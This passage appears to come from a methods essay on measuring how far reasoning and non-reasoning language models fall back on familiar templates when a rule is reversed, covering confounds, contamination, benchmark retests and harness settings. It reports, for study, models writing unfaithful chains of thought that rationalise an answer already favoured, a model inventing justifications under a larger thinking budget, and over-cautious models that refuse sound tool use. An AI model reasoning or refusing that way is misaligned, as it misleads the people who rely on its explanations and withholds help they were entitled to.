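With OpenToM as the training data, the same method had the opposite effect. Training with thinking and reward raised accuracy on ToMATO from 67.5% to 70.4% and on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 71.0%, although the model had trained on neither. Transfer therefore depended on the training data, because the reward favours reasoning over a shortcut only where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

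## What confounds a comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models

Few testers have the computing power to train several copies of one base model, so most compare models that are already released. In such a comparison, the polarity gap can shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to templates, and each reason needs its own control.

### General ability

Reasoning-trained models are usually better at solving problems, which can raise their accuracy on reversed-rule tests even if they don't rely less on templates. The table applies the mixture model to an imaginary non-reasoning model and two imaginary reasoning models.

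| Model | Standard | Reversed | Template share | Accuracy in applying the rule | Control, if it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reasoning, A | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Reasoning, B | 95% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Model A scores 20 points higher than the non-reasoning model in both conditions, so the gap between them is still 40 points and its template share is still 0.40. In the other 60% of cases, Model A applies the rule correctly at a rate of 0.50/0.60 = 0.83, compared with 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 for the non-reasoning model. Model B has a much smaller template share.

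The last column uses the rival account, in which control comes before the template. Control rises from 0 to 0.40 in model A, so A looks better at overriding its template. The two accounts disagree only about whether A's template has lost influence. Under both, A uses the rule, and the non-reasoning model may never have used it, because guessing between two possible answers gives an accuracy of 0.50. Model B improves under both accounts, so a result like B's is much easier to interpret.

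A tester can control for ability by adding rules that have no usual answer, such as one that outputs "dog" for numbers above 5. If a reasoning model gains as much on these neutral rules as on reversed ones, it has probably just become better at applying rules.

Another option is to keep only problems that every model can solve. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* before interfering with the reasoning of nine models, so that any later errors would come from the interference. Their final set had 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems. In a polarity test, this filter works on the neutral rules but not on the standard prompts, which a model can solve with the template alone. Filtering on the neutral rules leaves only fairly easy items, however.

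### A preference for one answer

Suppose a model ignores the insurance prompt and answers "approve" 80% of the time. On claims from day 12, it scores 80% under the standard rule and 20% under the reversed one, which looks like a template share of 0.60. If thinking makes it answer "approve" only half the time, it scores 50% under both rules and the gap disappears, although the model still ignores the rule. A shift toward "approve" could instead hide an improvement. Adding an equal number of late claims removes the false gap, because the model then scores 50% under each rule.

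Signal-detection theory gives names to the two things that a simple accuracy score mixes up. Sensitivity is how well a model distinguishes cases that call for "approve" from cases that don't. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it answers "approve". If H is the share of "approve" answers where "approve" is right, and F is the share where it is wrong, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

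criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. The model that ignores the prompt has H = F = 0.8, so its sensitivity is 0 and its criterion is −0.84, which means it approves too readily. A model with H = 0.8 and F = 0.2 has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a criterion of 0.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses this distinction to study decisions about tools. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a room that is either very dry or dangerously wet, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3. Sensitivity is how steeply a model's rate of "Yes" answers rises with this score, and the criterion is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50% "Yes". A criterion above zero means the model says "Yes"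 too rarely.

A high criterion can mean that a model is reluctant to act or that it prefers the word "No". Asking instead whether using the tool is a mistake separates these explanations, because "No" then favours acting. Converting all answers into "act" or "don't act" and averaging the criteria from the two wordings cancels the word preference. For Qwen3.5-4B, the criterion was about +3.6 with the original wording and −0.4 after averaging, so its apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for "No". For Microsoft's phi-4, it was +1.5 originally and +2.2 after averaging, so its caution didn't come from a preference for "No". Seven of the 16 models kept the same stance under all three reversed wordings.

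Those tests ran with thinking off. In a separate comparison of thinking off and on, thinking significantly raised sensitivity in four models with up to 4 billion parameters, but in none of the six larger models. In several of the larger models, it shifted the criterion instead. Qwen3.5-27B's criterion fell from 2.67 to 1.57, while its sensitivity went from 0.57 to 0.53. Asked about using a rivet gun on a very loose joint, this model wrongly answered "No" without thinking and correctly answered "Yes" with it. For a jammed joint, it correctly answered "No" both times. Over all the questions, thinking mainly made the model more likely to say "Yes", although this pair alone would suggest that thinking improved its judgement.

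Thinking did reduce answer bias in another test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" They flagged a pair if the model was far less accurate on one question than on the other and its errors followed a general preference for "Yes" or "No" on that type of question. They flagged 1.84% of the pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, but two pairs, or 0.04%, with thinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as the non-thinking 3.7 version but had 0.45% of its pairs flagged, so general ability doesn't fully explain such differences.

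### Base model, size, date and training data

Of the available comparisons, those that turn thinking on and off in one model are the best controlled, followed by those between paired releases from one family, and then those between unrelated models.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on and off in one model | Weights, size, training data | The chain of thought and the setting that controls it |
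| Paired releases of the same size | Usually the base model | All later training |
| Unrelated models | The test | Maker, size, date, training data and method |

Von Recum and colleagues report results from a test in which models must find the first mistake in a chain of thought. The results show how much the choice of comparison model matters. Qwen3-30B Thinking and Instruct are paired releases, while GPT-4 is an older model from another company.

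| Task | Qwen3-30B Thinking | Qwen3-30B Instruct | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 76.4% | 76.0% | 44.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 83.8% | 82.9% | 62.3% |
| Word sorting | 50.8% | 2.8% | 35.0% |

The Thinking version seems to do much better than GPT-4 on the first two tasks, but the paired Instruct version does almost as well. On word sorting, the gap between Thinking and Instruct is larger than the gap between Thinking and GPT-4. Comparing a reasoning model with an unrelated model instead of its paired release can therefore make reasoning training look either more or less useful. The 2.8% score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format.

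Answer preferences also vary between releases. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, two non-reasoning versions of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, although they were the same size. A tester can also include the base model to see what each later stage of training changes. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes a design that gives the same test to the base, instruction-tuned and thinking versions of one model family at the same size.

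Turning thinking off doesn't undo the changes reasoning training made to a model's weights, so comparing the two modes doesn't measure the effect of that training. To see how much this matters, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 maths examples each: one on only long chains of thought, one on only short solutions, and a hybrid on both.

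On MATH500, turning thinking off lowered the hybrid model's accuracy by about 9 points, from 86.1% to 77.4%. The copy trained only on long reasoning chains scored 86.7%, about 34 points higher than the copy trained only on short solutions, which scored 53.1%. The hybrid still did much of its reasoning with thinking off, writing about 3,000 tokens per answer compared with 430 for the short-solution copy. The 34-point gap may overstate the effect of training on chains, though, because the chains came from DeepSeek-R1 and the short solutions came from another collection.

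Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, removed that difference by having the same Qwen3 model write both kinds of training example, with its thinking on or off. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on reasoning chains scored 66.3% on open-ended maths, compared with 45.0% for the model trained without them. However, the chains made the training outputs 5 to 20 times longer, so the reasoning models used far more computing power. At equal computing power, the non-reasoning models had the best accuracy, or close to it, in most settings. A tester who wants to know which kind of model is more reliable for a given amount of computing power should therefore include a larger non-reasoning model in the comparison.

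### Token limits, answer-only prompts and hidden reasoning

An answer-only prompt puts a non-reasoning model at a disadvantage when the reasoning model can think before answering, as in the card-puzzle study by Abe and colleagues. Giving the non-reasoning model a chain-of-thought prompt reduces this imbalance. It also allows a comparison of chains of thought produced only by prompting with those produced by training.

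A token limit has the opposite effect if it cuts off long chains of thought. Suppose a reasoning model gets 90% of its finished answers right under either rule, but the limit cuts off 2% of its answers under the standard rule and 15% under the reversed rule. Counting unfinished answers as wrong gives accuracies of 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2% and 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%, a gap of almost 12 points due entirely to the limit. This concern is realistic because Claude and Gemini thought for longer on the levels of *Baba Is You* with odd rules.

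Leaving out the unfinished answers can create the opposite error. In the models that Boizard and colleagues trained, reasoning chains that led to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those that led to right ones. Many of the unfinished answers would therefore probably have been wrong, and dropping them inflates accuracy. It is better to raise the limit until few answers hit it and to report the unfinished share for each rule.

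Even with enough tokens, a model's results can vary with its thinking budget. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of flagged pairs rose slightly. With the larger budget, Claude invented reasons for "Yes" or "No" on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information. Its very low rate at 1,024 tokens was therefore partly due to these refusals, so a test should report refusals separately too.

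Hidden reasoning makes the reasoning and non-reasoning settings look more alike than they are. A commercial model may reason without showing the text, or may have no option to turn reasoning off. Open models can also move their reasoning into the visible answer. Wang and colleagues used another model to check answers from three Qwen3 models with thinking off, and it found reasoning in 92–100% of them. This is partly expected, since the prompt in the example they give asked for step-by-step reasoning. But the answers also contained words such as "wait", which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never used. Testers can prevent this by limiting the answer to a few tokens or by checking the length of the output. A strict limit may put the model in an unfamiliar format, however, so a careful tester runs the "off" setting both with and without the limit.

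### Contaminated, ambiguous and harder items

Contamination means that a model has seen test items or their answers during training. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) warns that scores on public tests may partly reflect memory. In a polarity test, memorising the standard answer widens the gap between standard and reversed scores, while memorising the reversed answer narrows it. In many comparisons the reasoning model is newer, so it has had more time to encounter both answers. Testers can reduce the problem by writing new cases and rules and keeping them private until all the models have taken the test. Rewording an old puzzle helps less, because a model may still recognise it.

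Ambiguous items usually widen the gap between the standard and reversed conditions, because the familiar reading is right only in the standard condition. They may hurt reasoning models more, since a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for treating an odd condition as a typo. Arcuschin and colleagues removed question pairs where the same answer to both could be reasonable. They also ran a separate test of questions about which place lies further south, using places with almost the same longitude, and the main results held for six models. Allowing "N/A" as an answer in another version slightly reduced the inconsistency in most models.

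A reversed rule can also be harder to apply than the standard one, for example because it contains an extra "not". Suppose neither model uses a template. The non-reasoning model applies the standard rule with 90% accuracy and the reversed rule with 60%, while the reasoning model scores 98% and 90%. The gap is 30 points for the non-reasoning model and 8 for the reasoning model, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less template use.

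The neutral rules provide a correction. If the two rules are equally unfamiliar in content but one has the harder wording, the difference in accuracy between them, g, measures the extra difficulty. With G for the ordinary polarity gap, the mixture model gives

template share = (G − g) / (1 − g).

If the gap is 25 points and the harder wording accounts for 10 of them, the template share is 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17, instead of 0.25. This correction assumes that the harder wording lowers accuracy as much in familiar cases as in neutral ones. Adding some cases where the harder-worded rule supports the usual answer would help check this.

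### What a written trace can prove

A chain of thought that states the reversed rule and applies it step by step does not prove that the model followed the rule, because a model can write a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in another way. Relying on such traces also favours reasoning models, because a model that answers directly leaves no trace to judge.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered "No", because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered "No" again, arguing that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. Each chain of reasoning seems reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model was justifying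 an answer it already favored. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of such preferences inside a model before its reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts a model recalls.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning behind opposite answers. The study gave eight models documents that contradicted facts the models might have learned in training. In one prompt, the user presented the document as a source after the model had answered. In another, the model had to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

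The reasoning texts in these 71 pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.817 when a model gave the same answer both times, and 0.140 for texts about unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer, comet discoverer and guitar teacher, but accepted the document's claim that he was a politician only once.

The high similarity shows that a long, sensible passage about the facts is little evidence of why a model chose one answer over the other. It doesn't prove that the reasoning was a pretence, because two accurate explanations about the same person would naturally repeat the same facts. Likewise, two correct chains about the claim from day 12 could differ only in the rule and the verdict. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" before comparing the texts, and those phrases may contain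 the reason for the different answers.

GPT-4o was the exception, as its reasoning changed significantly with its answer. For models with thinking on, the internal thinking differed more between opposite answers than the explanation shown to the user did, but this gap came mostly from Gemini. These differences between models are uncertain because each model had only 3 to 13 pairs. The study also covers only factual questions.

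Researchers still disagree about what reasoning traces reveal, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as far from settled. Some of the evidence for doubting traces comes from problems whose steps a program can check. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), 31.6% of the correct answers to the hardest maths problems came with an invalid trace. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still solved 82% of familiar problems but never wrote a valid trace. The paper points out that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

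*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It examined the internals of nine open models and found that they had often settled on an answer well before their chains stated it. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which chains tended to reflect a model's reasoning when the model needed them to solve the task. Models may need a chain more for reversed rules than for standard ones. But *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models with a strong prior belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a chain, and a strong template may have the same effect.

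A better test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends. For the insurance claim, one could replace "the rule rejects early claims" with "the rule approves early claims" in the trace and let the model continue. If the verdict reliably changes to match the edit, the model is probably using that sentence. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected the mistake using the prompt. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues tested usually recovered from false steps in their traces, often after expressing doubt.

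### A minimal design

A small study needs a set of matched pairs, each with the same case under a standard and a reversed rule, and one model with a thinking mode. The model answers every prompt with thinking off and on, which gives four combinations of rule and thinking setting. The numbers below are invented results for 200 pairs.

| Setting | Standard rule | Reversed rule | Polarity gap | Both right |
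|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 50% |
| Thinking on | 92% | 76% | 16 points | 70% |

The study should make "approve" and "reject" each correct half the time in every cell, and include neutral rules to measure ability and difficulty. Using a chain-of-thought prompt with thinking off shows whether ordinary prompting has the same effect as turning thinking on. To isolate the effect of reasoning training itself, the study also has to compare models trained in different ways from the same base.

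Thinking raised joint accuracy by 20 points in this example, but some of that gain comes from general ability. Under the mixture model, accuracy in applying the rule rose from 0.80 to 0.90. The evidence about templates is the 9-point fall in the gap, and 200 pairs are too few to measure it well. If the errors with thinking on are unrelated to those with thinking off, the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 2. With 800 pairs and the same percentages, the interval would run from a fall of about 15 points to a fall of about 3.

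To calculate such an interval from actual results, one can repeatedly sample whole pairs at random, with replacement, and compute the change in the gap each time. Each pair has to keep all four of its answers, because they concern the same case and aren't independent. Asking the same question ten times reduces the noise in each answer but doesn't add new pairs. If several pairs are variations on one story, one should sample whole stories, much as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* samples all the questions about one situation together.

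## How the gap is measured across model generations

Suppose one team finds a polarity gap of 25 points in a model from 2024, and another finds a gap of 9 points in a model from 2026. The newer model may rely less on templates, but the gap could also be smaller because the second team used easier rules, allowed more thinking, or asked questions that were in the newer model's training data. Only a test that holds these conditions fixed can show that the models changed.

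### What has to stay the same

The old and new models need the same pairs of prompts and the same scoring. Rerunning the old model is safer than copying its published score, since the prompt format or the software may have changed. If the rerun reproduces the published score, the new setup is probably comparable. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which presents a method for generating altered maths problems, suggests including older models to show progress and non-reasoning models to isolate the benefit of reasoning.

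To detect contamination, the tester also needs newly written pairs. Suppose a newer model gets 95% of the old reversed prompts right but only 80% of the new ones. To check whether the new prompts are harder, the tester can run both sets on an older model, released before anyone published either set. If the older model gets 60% right on both, the sets are about equally hard, and the newer model's extra 15 points on the old set probably come from having seen it.

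Recording only that thinking was "on" leaves out other settings that can change a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official setup deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it used the same model in both runs. Someone who tested an old model with the first setup and a new model with the second would credit the new model with a gain that came from the test software.

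### Floors and ceilings

A gap can also vanish because the test has become too easy. In the card puzzles of Abe and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 deontic problems, leaving no gap to measure between the different forms of the rule. Even on problems of this kind, its true error rate could be almost 4%, because a model with that rate would still get all 80 right about 5% of the time (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same model solved only 70% of the descriptive problems, so its perfect deontic score does not show that it would handle every negated rule equally well.

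A model might fall back on a template only when the stated rule is hard to apply. For example, it could score 100% in both conditions with the simple insurance rule, but 95% in the standard condition and 70% in the reversed one with a rule that has three exceptions. A tester who used only the simple rule would conclude that the model had stopped relying on the template. Testers can therefore benefit from keeping harder items in reserve and adding them once scores approach 100%, while continuing to run the old ones.

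Very low scores also hide a gap. If three generations of a model score 5%, 70% and 100% in the standard condition and 0%, 40% and 100% in the reversed one, the gap goes from 5 points to 30 and then to zero. The rise doesn't mean the second generation follows rules less well than the first, because the first could hardly solve the problems at all. Publishing both accuracies along with the gap makes this visible.

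### GSM-Symbolic and its retests

The fullest example of a retest is in school maths. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school maths problems, and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. They also made a version with distractors, remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185.

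| Model | Reasoning-trained | Original problems | New names and numbers | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | No | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | No | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as a sign that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The distractors lowered the score of o1-preview, a reasoning model, by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 32, but o1-mini's score fell almost as much as GPT-4o's.

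The evidence for the smaller drops, from new names and numbers, was weaker than it seemed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact when they compared it with the scores on the variants. They acknowledge that their results would not be statistically significant under the two-sample test that critics prefer.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the original 25 models and fitted this equation to the answers of each:

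log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁V + b₂γ + u.

V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original problem, so b₁ measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. The difficulty that a problem shares with all its variants is u. Including it keeps 50 versions of one hard problem from counting as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The term γ measures how large the numbers in a question are by adding their base-10 logarithms. For a question that contains 5, 40 and 300, the sum is 0.7 + 1.6 + 2.5 = 4.8. γ is then shifted so that its average is zero.

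Without γ in the equation, only eight of the 20 models changed significantly. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged the difference unimportant. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. A non-significant drop can still be real, because an accuracy of 80% on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and a test of this size can easily miss a loss of 3 or 4 points. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the reanalysis leaves out the distractors.

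An informal replication in 2026 tested GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten variants of each of the 100 problems. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the distractor problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distractors. With all the new distractors included, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024.

GPT-5.5 then checked whether each distractor was irrelevant and accepted only 117 of 945. For example, it accepted a remark about unpaid leave in February when the question concerned a later month. It rejected a remark that some of a player's three-point shots were later found to be two-pointers, since that could change the total. On the accepted problems, the models' accuracy was 0 to 2 points lower than without distractors. None of these drops was distinguishable from zero, based on intervals calculated by resampling the 100 original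 problems together with their variants.

This retest shows why comparisons should include old models. GPT-4o's drop also disappeared, so the choice of distractors explains the result better than the choice of model does. If the retest had included only the two Claude models, their tiny drops might have looked like progress since 2024.

The filter may remove too much. The language model that checks the distractors might misclassify as relevant the same ones that confuse other models, and the check would then delete the problems that models get wrong. A second checking model accepted about three times as many distractors and the drops remained indistinguishable from zero, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The replication also can't show how many of the original distractors were ambiguous. At least one was unambiguous, in a problem where a shopper buys supplies for $291 at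 current prices and prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview applied the 10% anyway and answered $261.90.

None of these tests reverses a rule. New numbers change the answer but not the method, so a model can still apply the familiar solution. A distractor changes neither. A model could therefore show no drop on GSM-Symbolic and still have a large polarity gap.

### Alice's brothers and leaked questions

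Another well-known test of surface variation is the "Alice in Wonderland" problem of Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Changing N and M shouldn't affect the difficulty, yet GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. The models did well on easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, so neither the arithmetic nor the family relations were too hard for them.

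A model can also appear to have improved because the test problem leaked into its training data. Nezhurina and colleagues first published this problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly all versions of the published problem, including one that replaced Alice with Bob, but did much worse on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that the published problem had entered Claude's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the published problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most versions of that problem, but it failed the unpublished one. This makes a leak plausible but doesn't prove that Claude's training data contained the problem, since the unpublished version could also be slightly harder.

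For reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues used less exposed versions of their problem, including one about male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 solved 58.8% of the friends problems. DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model R1 was built from, averaged below 20% across this and two harder versions. R1's accuracy still varied widely with the numbers in the problem, so reasoning training had raised the average without making the model reliable. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's output, scored 94.3% on the harder maths of MATH-500 but 0.3% on the friends problems.

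The main results cover models only up to 2025, so they can't show whether current models still vary this much. Anyone testing current models needs new versions of these problems as well as the originals, because the originals are all public now.

### New games mistaken for old ones

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) provides evidence from newer models. ARC Prize, the foundation that published it and runs the puzzle games OpenAI later used, examined 160 runs of the two models on its public games. It wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. On the official test, which uses other games, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

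One common error was to mistake a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's guess that "the central object might be the ball". The model then used its moves to pursue the wrong ideas.

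One case from Opus 4.7 resembles a polarity test. The model won the first level of a game while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy enough for this to work. It failed the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes, because it kept acting on a version of the same theory. As in a standard condition, a model could pass the first level with either the right rule or a wrong one.

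These runs support only tentative conclusions. ARC Prize doesn't report how often each error occurred. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the examples come from a separate run that encouraged it to describe its interpretation of the game, which may have prompted more comparisons with known games. The official setup, which deleted the reasoning after each move, may also have added to the confusion. According to OpenAI, this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again every time, and GPT-5.5 may have had the same trouble. Players also aren't told the rules, so starting from a familiar game can be a reasonable guess, as it was in the card games of Jin and colleagues.

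Scores have risen sharply since then. The table gives results on the games that ARC Prize doesn't publish in full.

| Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder, and the September 2026 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still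 a gain of 54.9 percentage points.

These scores don't show whether Astra still mistakes new games for familiar ones. It could start by treating a new game as a familiar one and correct itself after a few moves. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so it can't usually have spent many moves on a wrong approach there. ARC Prize also describes Astra's notes as compact, code-like models of each game, but doesn't report how often its first guess was a familiar game or what went wrong in the Standard runs that fell short.

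A more direct test would use pairs of new games that look like Breakout, with only one game in each pair following Breakout's rules. A third game with the unfamiliar rules but a neutral appearance would show how hard those rules are to learn. If a model did worse on the misleading game than on the neutral one, the resemblance to Breakout would be the likely cause.

### When both modes improve

The difference between thinking off and thinking on can also change from one generation to the next, because direct answers may improve along with long chains of thought. Suppose an older model has a polarity gap of 40 points with thinking off and 25 with it on, while a newer one has gaps of 12 and 8. Thinking reduces the gap by 15 points in the older model and by only 4 in the newer one. The newer model does better in both modes, and its gap is already small with thinking off, so the smaller reduction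 doesn't mean that thinking has become less useful for following rules.

The effect of a mode also depends on the rest of the setup, as ARC Prize's results for Astra show:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising reasoning from none to the maximum added 27.5 points with the Standard setup but only 1.9 with the Provider Adapter, where scores were already close to 100%. With the Standard setup, low reasoning scored worse than none, so a tester who compared only those two settings would have concluded that reasoning hurts. The "none" setting doesn't test purely direct answers, because the model could still write notes and return to them later.

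For a polarity test, it is therefore best to run all four combinations of the minimal design from the previous section on each model generation. Comparing the results shows whether a change in the gap comes from better direct answers, better use of the chain of thought, or both. If a model has several levels of thinking, at least one intermediate level is worth testing too.

### Which models the rule-reversal studies cover

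The next table lists some of the newest models in the main studies that reverse or alter a rule, excluding the training experiments. The last column gives the newest model that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning, using either a thinking mode or paired releases.

| Study | What changes | Among the newest models | Newest with and without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe and colleagues | "Not" in card-puzzle rules | gpt-oss, Qwen3 | – |
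| Hasan and colleagues | "Not" in the question | Claude Opus 4.7 | – |
| Chan and colleagues | A fact that defeats a logical form | GPT-4o | – |
| Ozeki and colleagues | Logical or everyday standard | OLMo 3.1 | OLMo 3.1 |
| Kou and colleagues | Question about "some" and "or" | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek V4 |
| *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* | Stated version of modal logic | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
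| Elkins and Chun | "Should" or "should not" | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
| *LPG* | A deleted policy clause | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
| Song and colleagues | Content policy for an image | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 |
| Weng and colleagues | Strict or lenient policy | GPT-5.6 Sol | – |
| Ong | Payoffs in a game | GPT-4o | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Rules of *Baba Is You* | Gemini 3 Pro | – |
| Co and Konuganti | Normal or atomic chess | GPT-5.4 | Only the effort varied |
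| Jang and colleagues | A condition in a known problem | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 |
| Malek and colleagues | A detail that makes a puzzle easy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Zhang and colleagues | Instructions against trained habits | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B |
| Wu, Court and Elsner | A new word meaning to use or ignore | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |

These rows don't form a trend, because each study has its own questions and scoring. The oldest evidence comes from the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, where thinking hurt most and the only results are for models from the first half of 2025. The newest comparison of thinking off and on comes from the translation test of Wu, Court and Elsner, where thinking helped GPT-5.5 but hurt two older Qwen models. That fits the idea that newer reasoning models use their chains of thought better, but the models also differ in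 maker and size.

The table has no result for GPT-6 Astra. Han and Kim tested still newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but they reworded rules without changing their meaning, so their results don't measure a polarity gap. An easy next step would be to run the altered puzzles of Jang and colleagues, plus new puzzles of the same kind, on Qwen3-32B and a current model, each with thinking off and on. If thinking again lowered Qwen3-32B's score by about 30 points but didn't lower the current model's score on either set, that would be good evidence of progress on this type of error.
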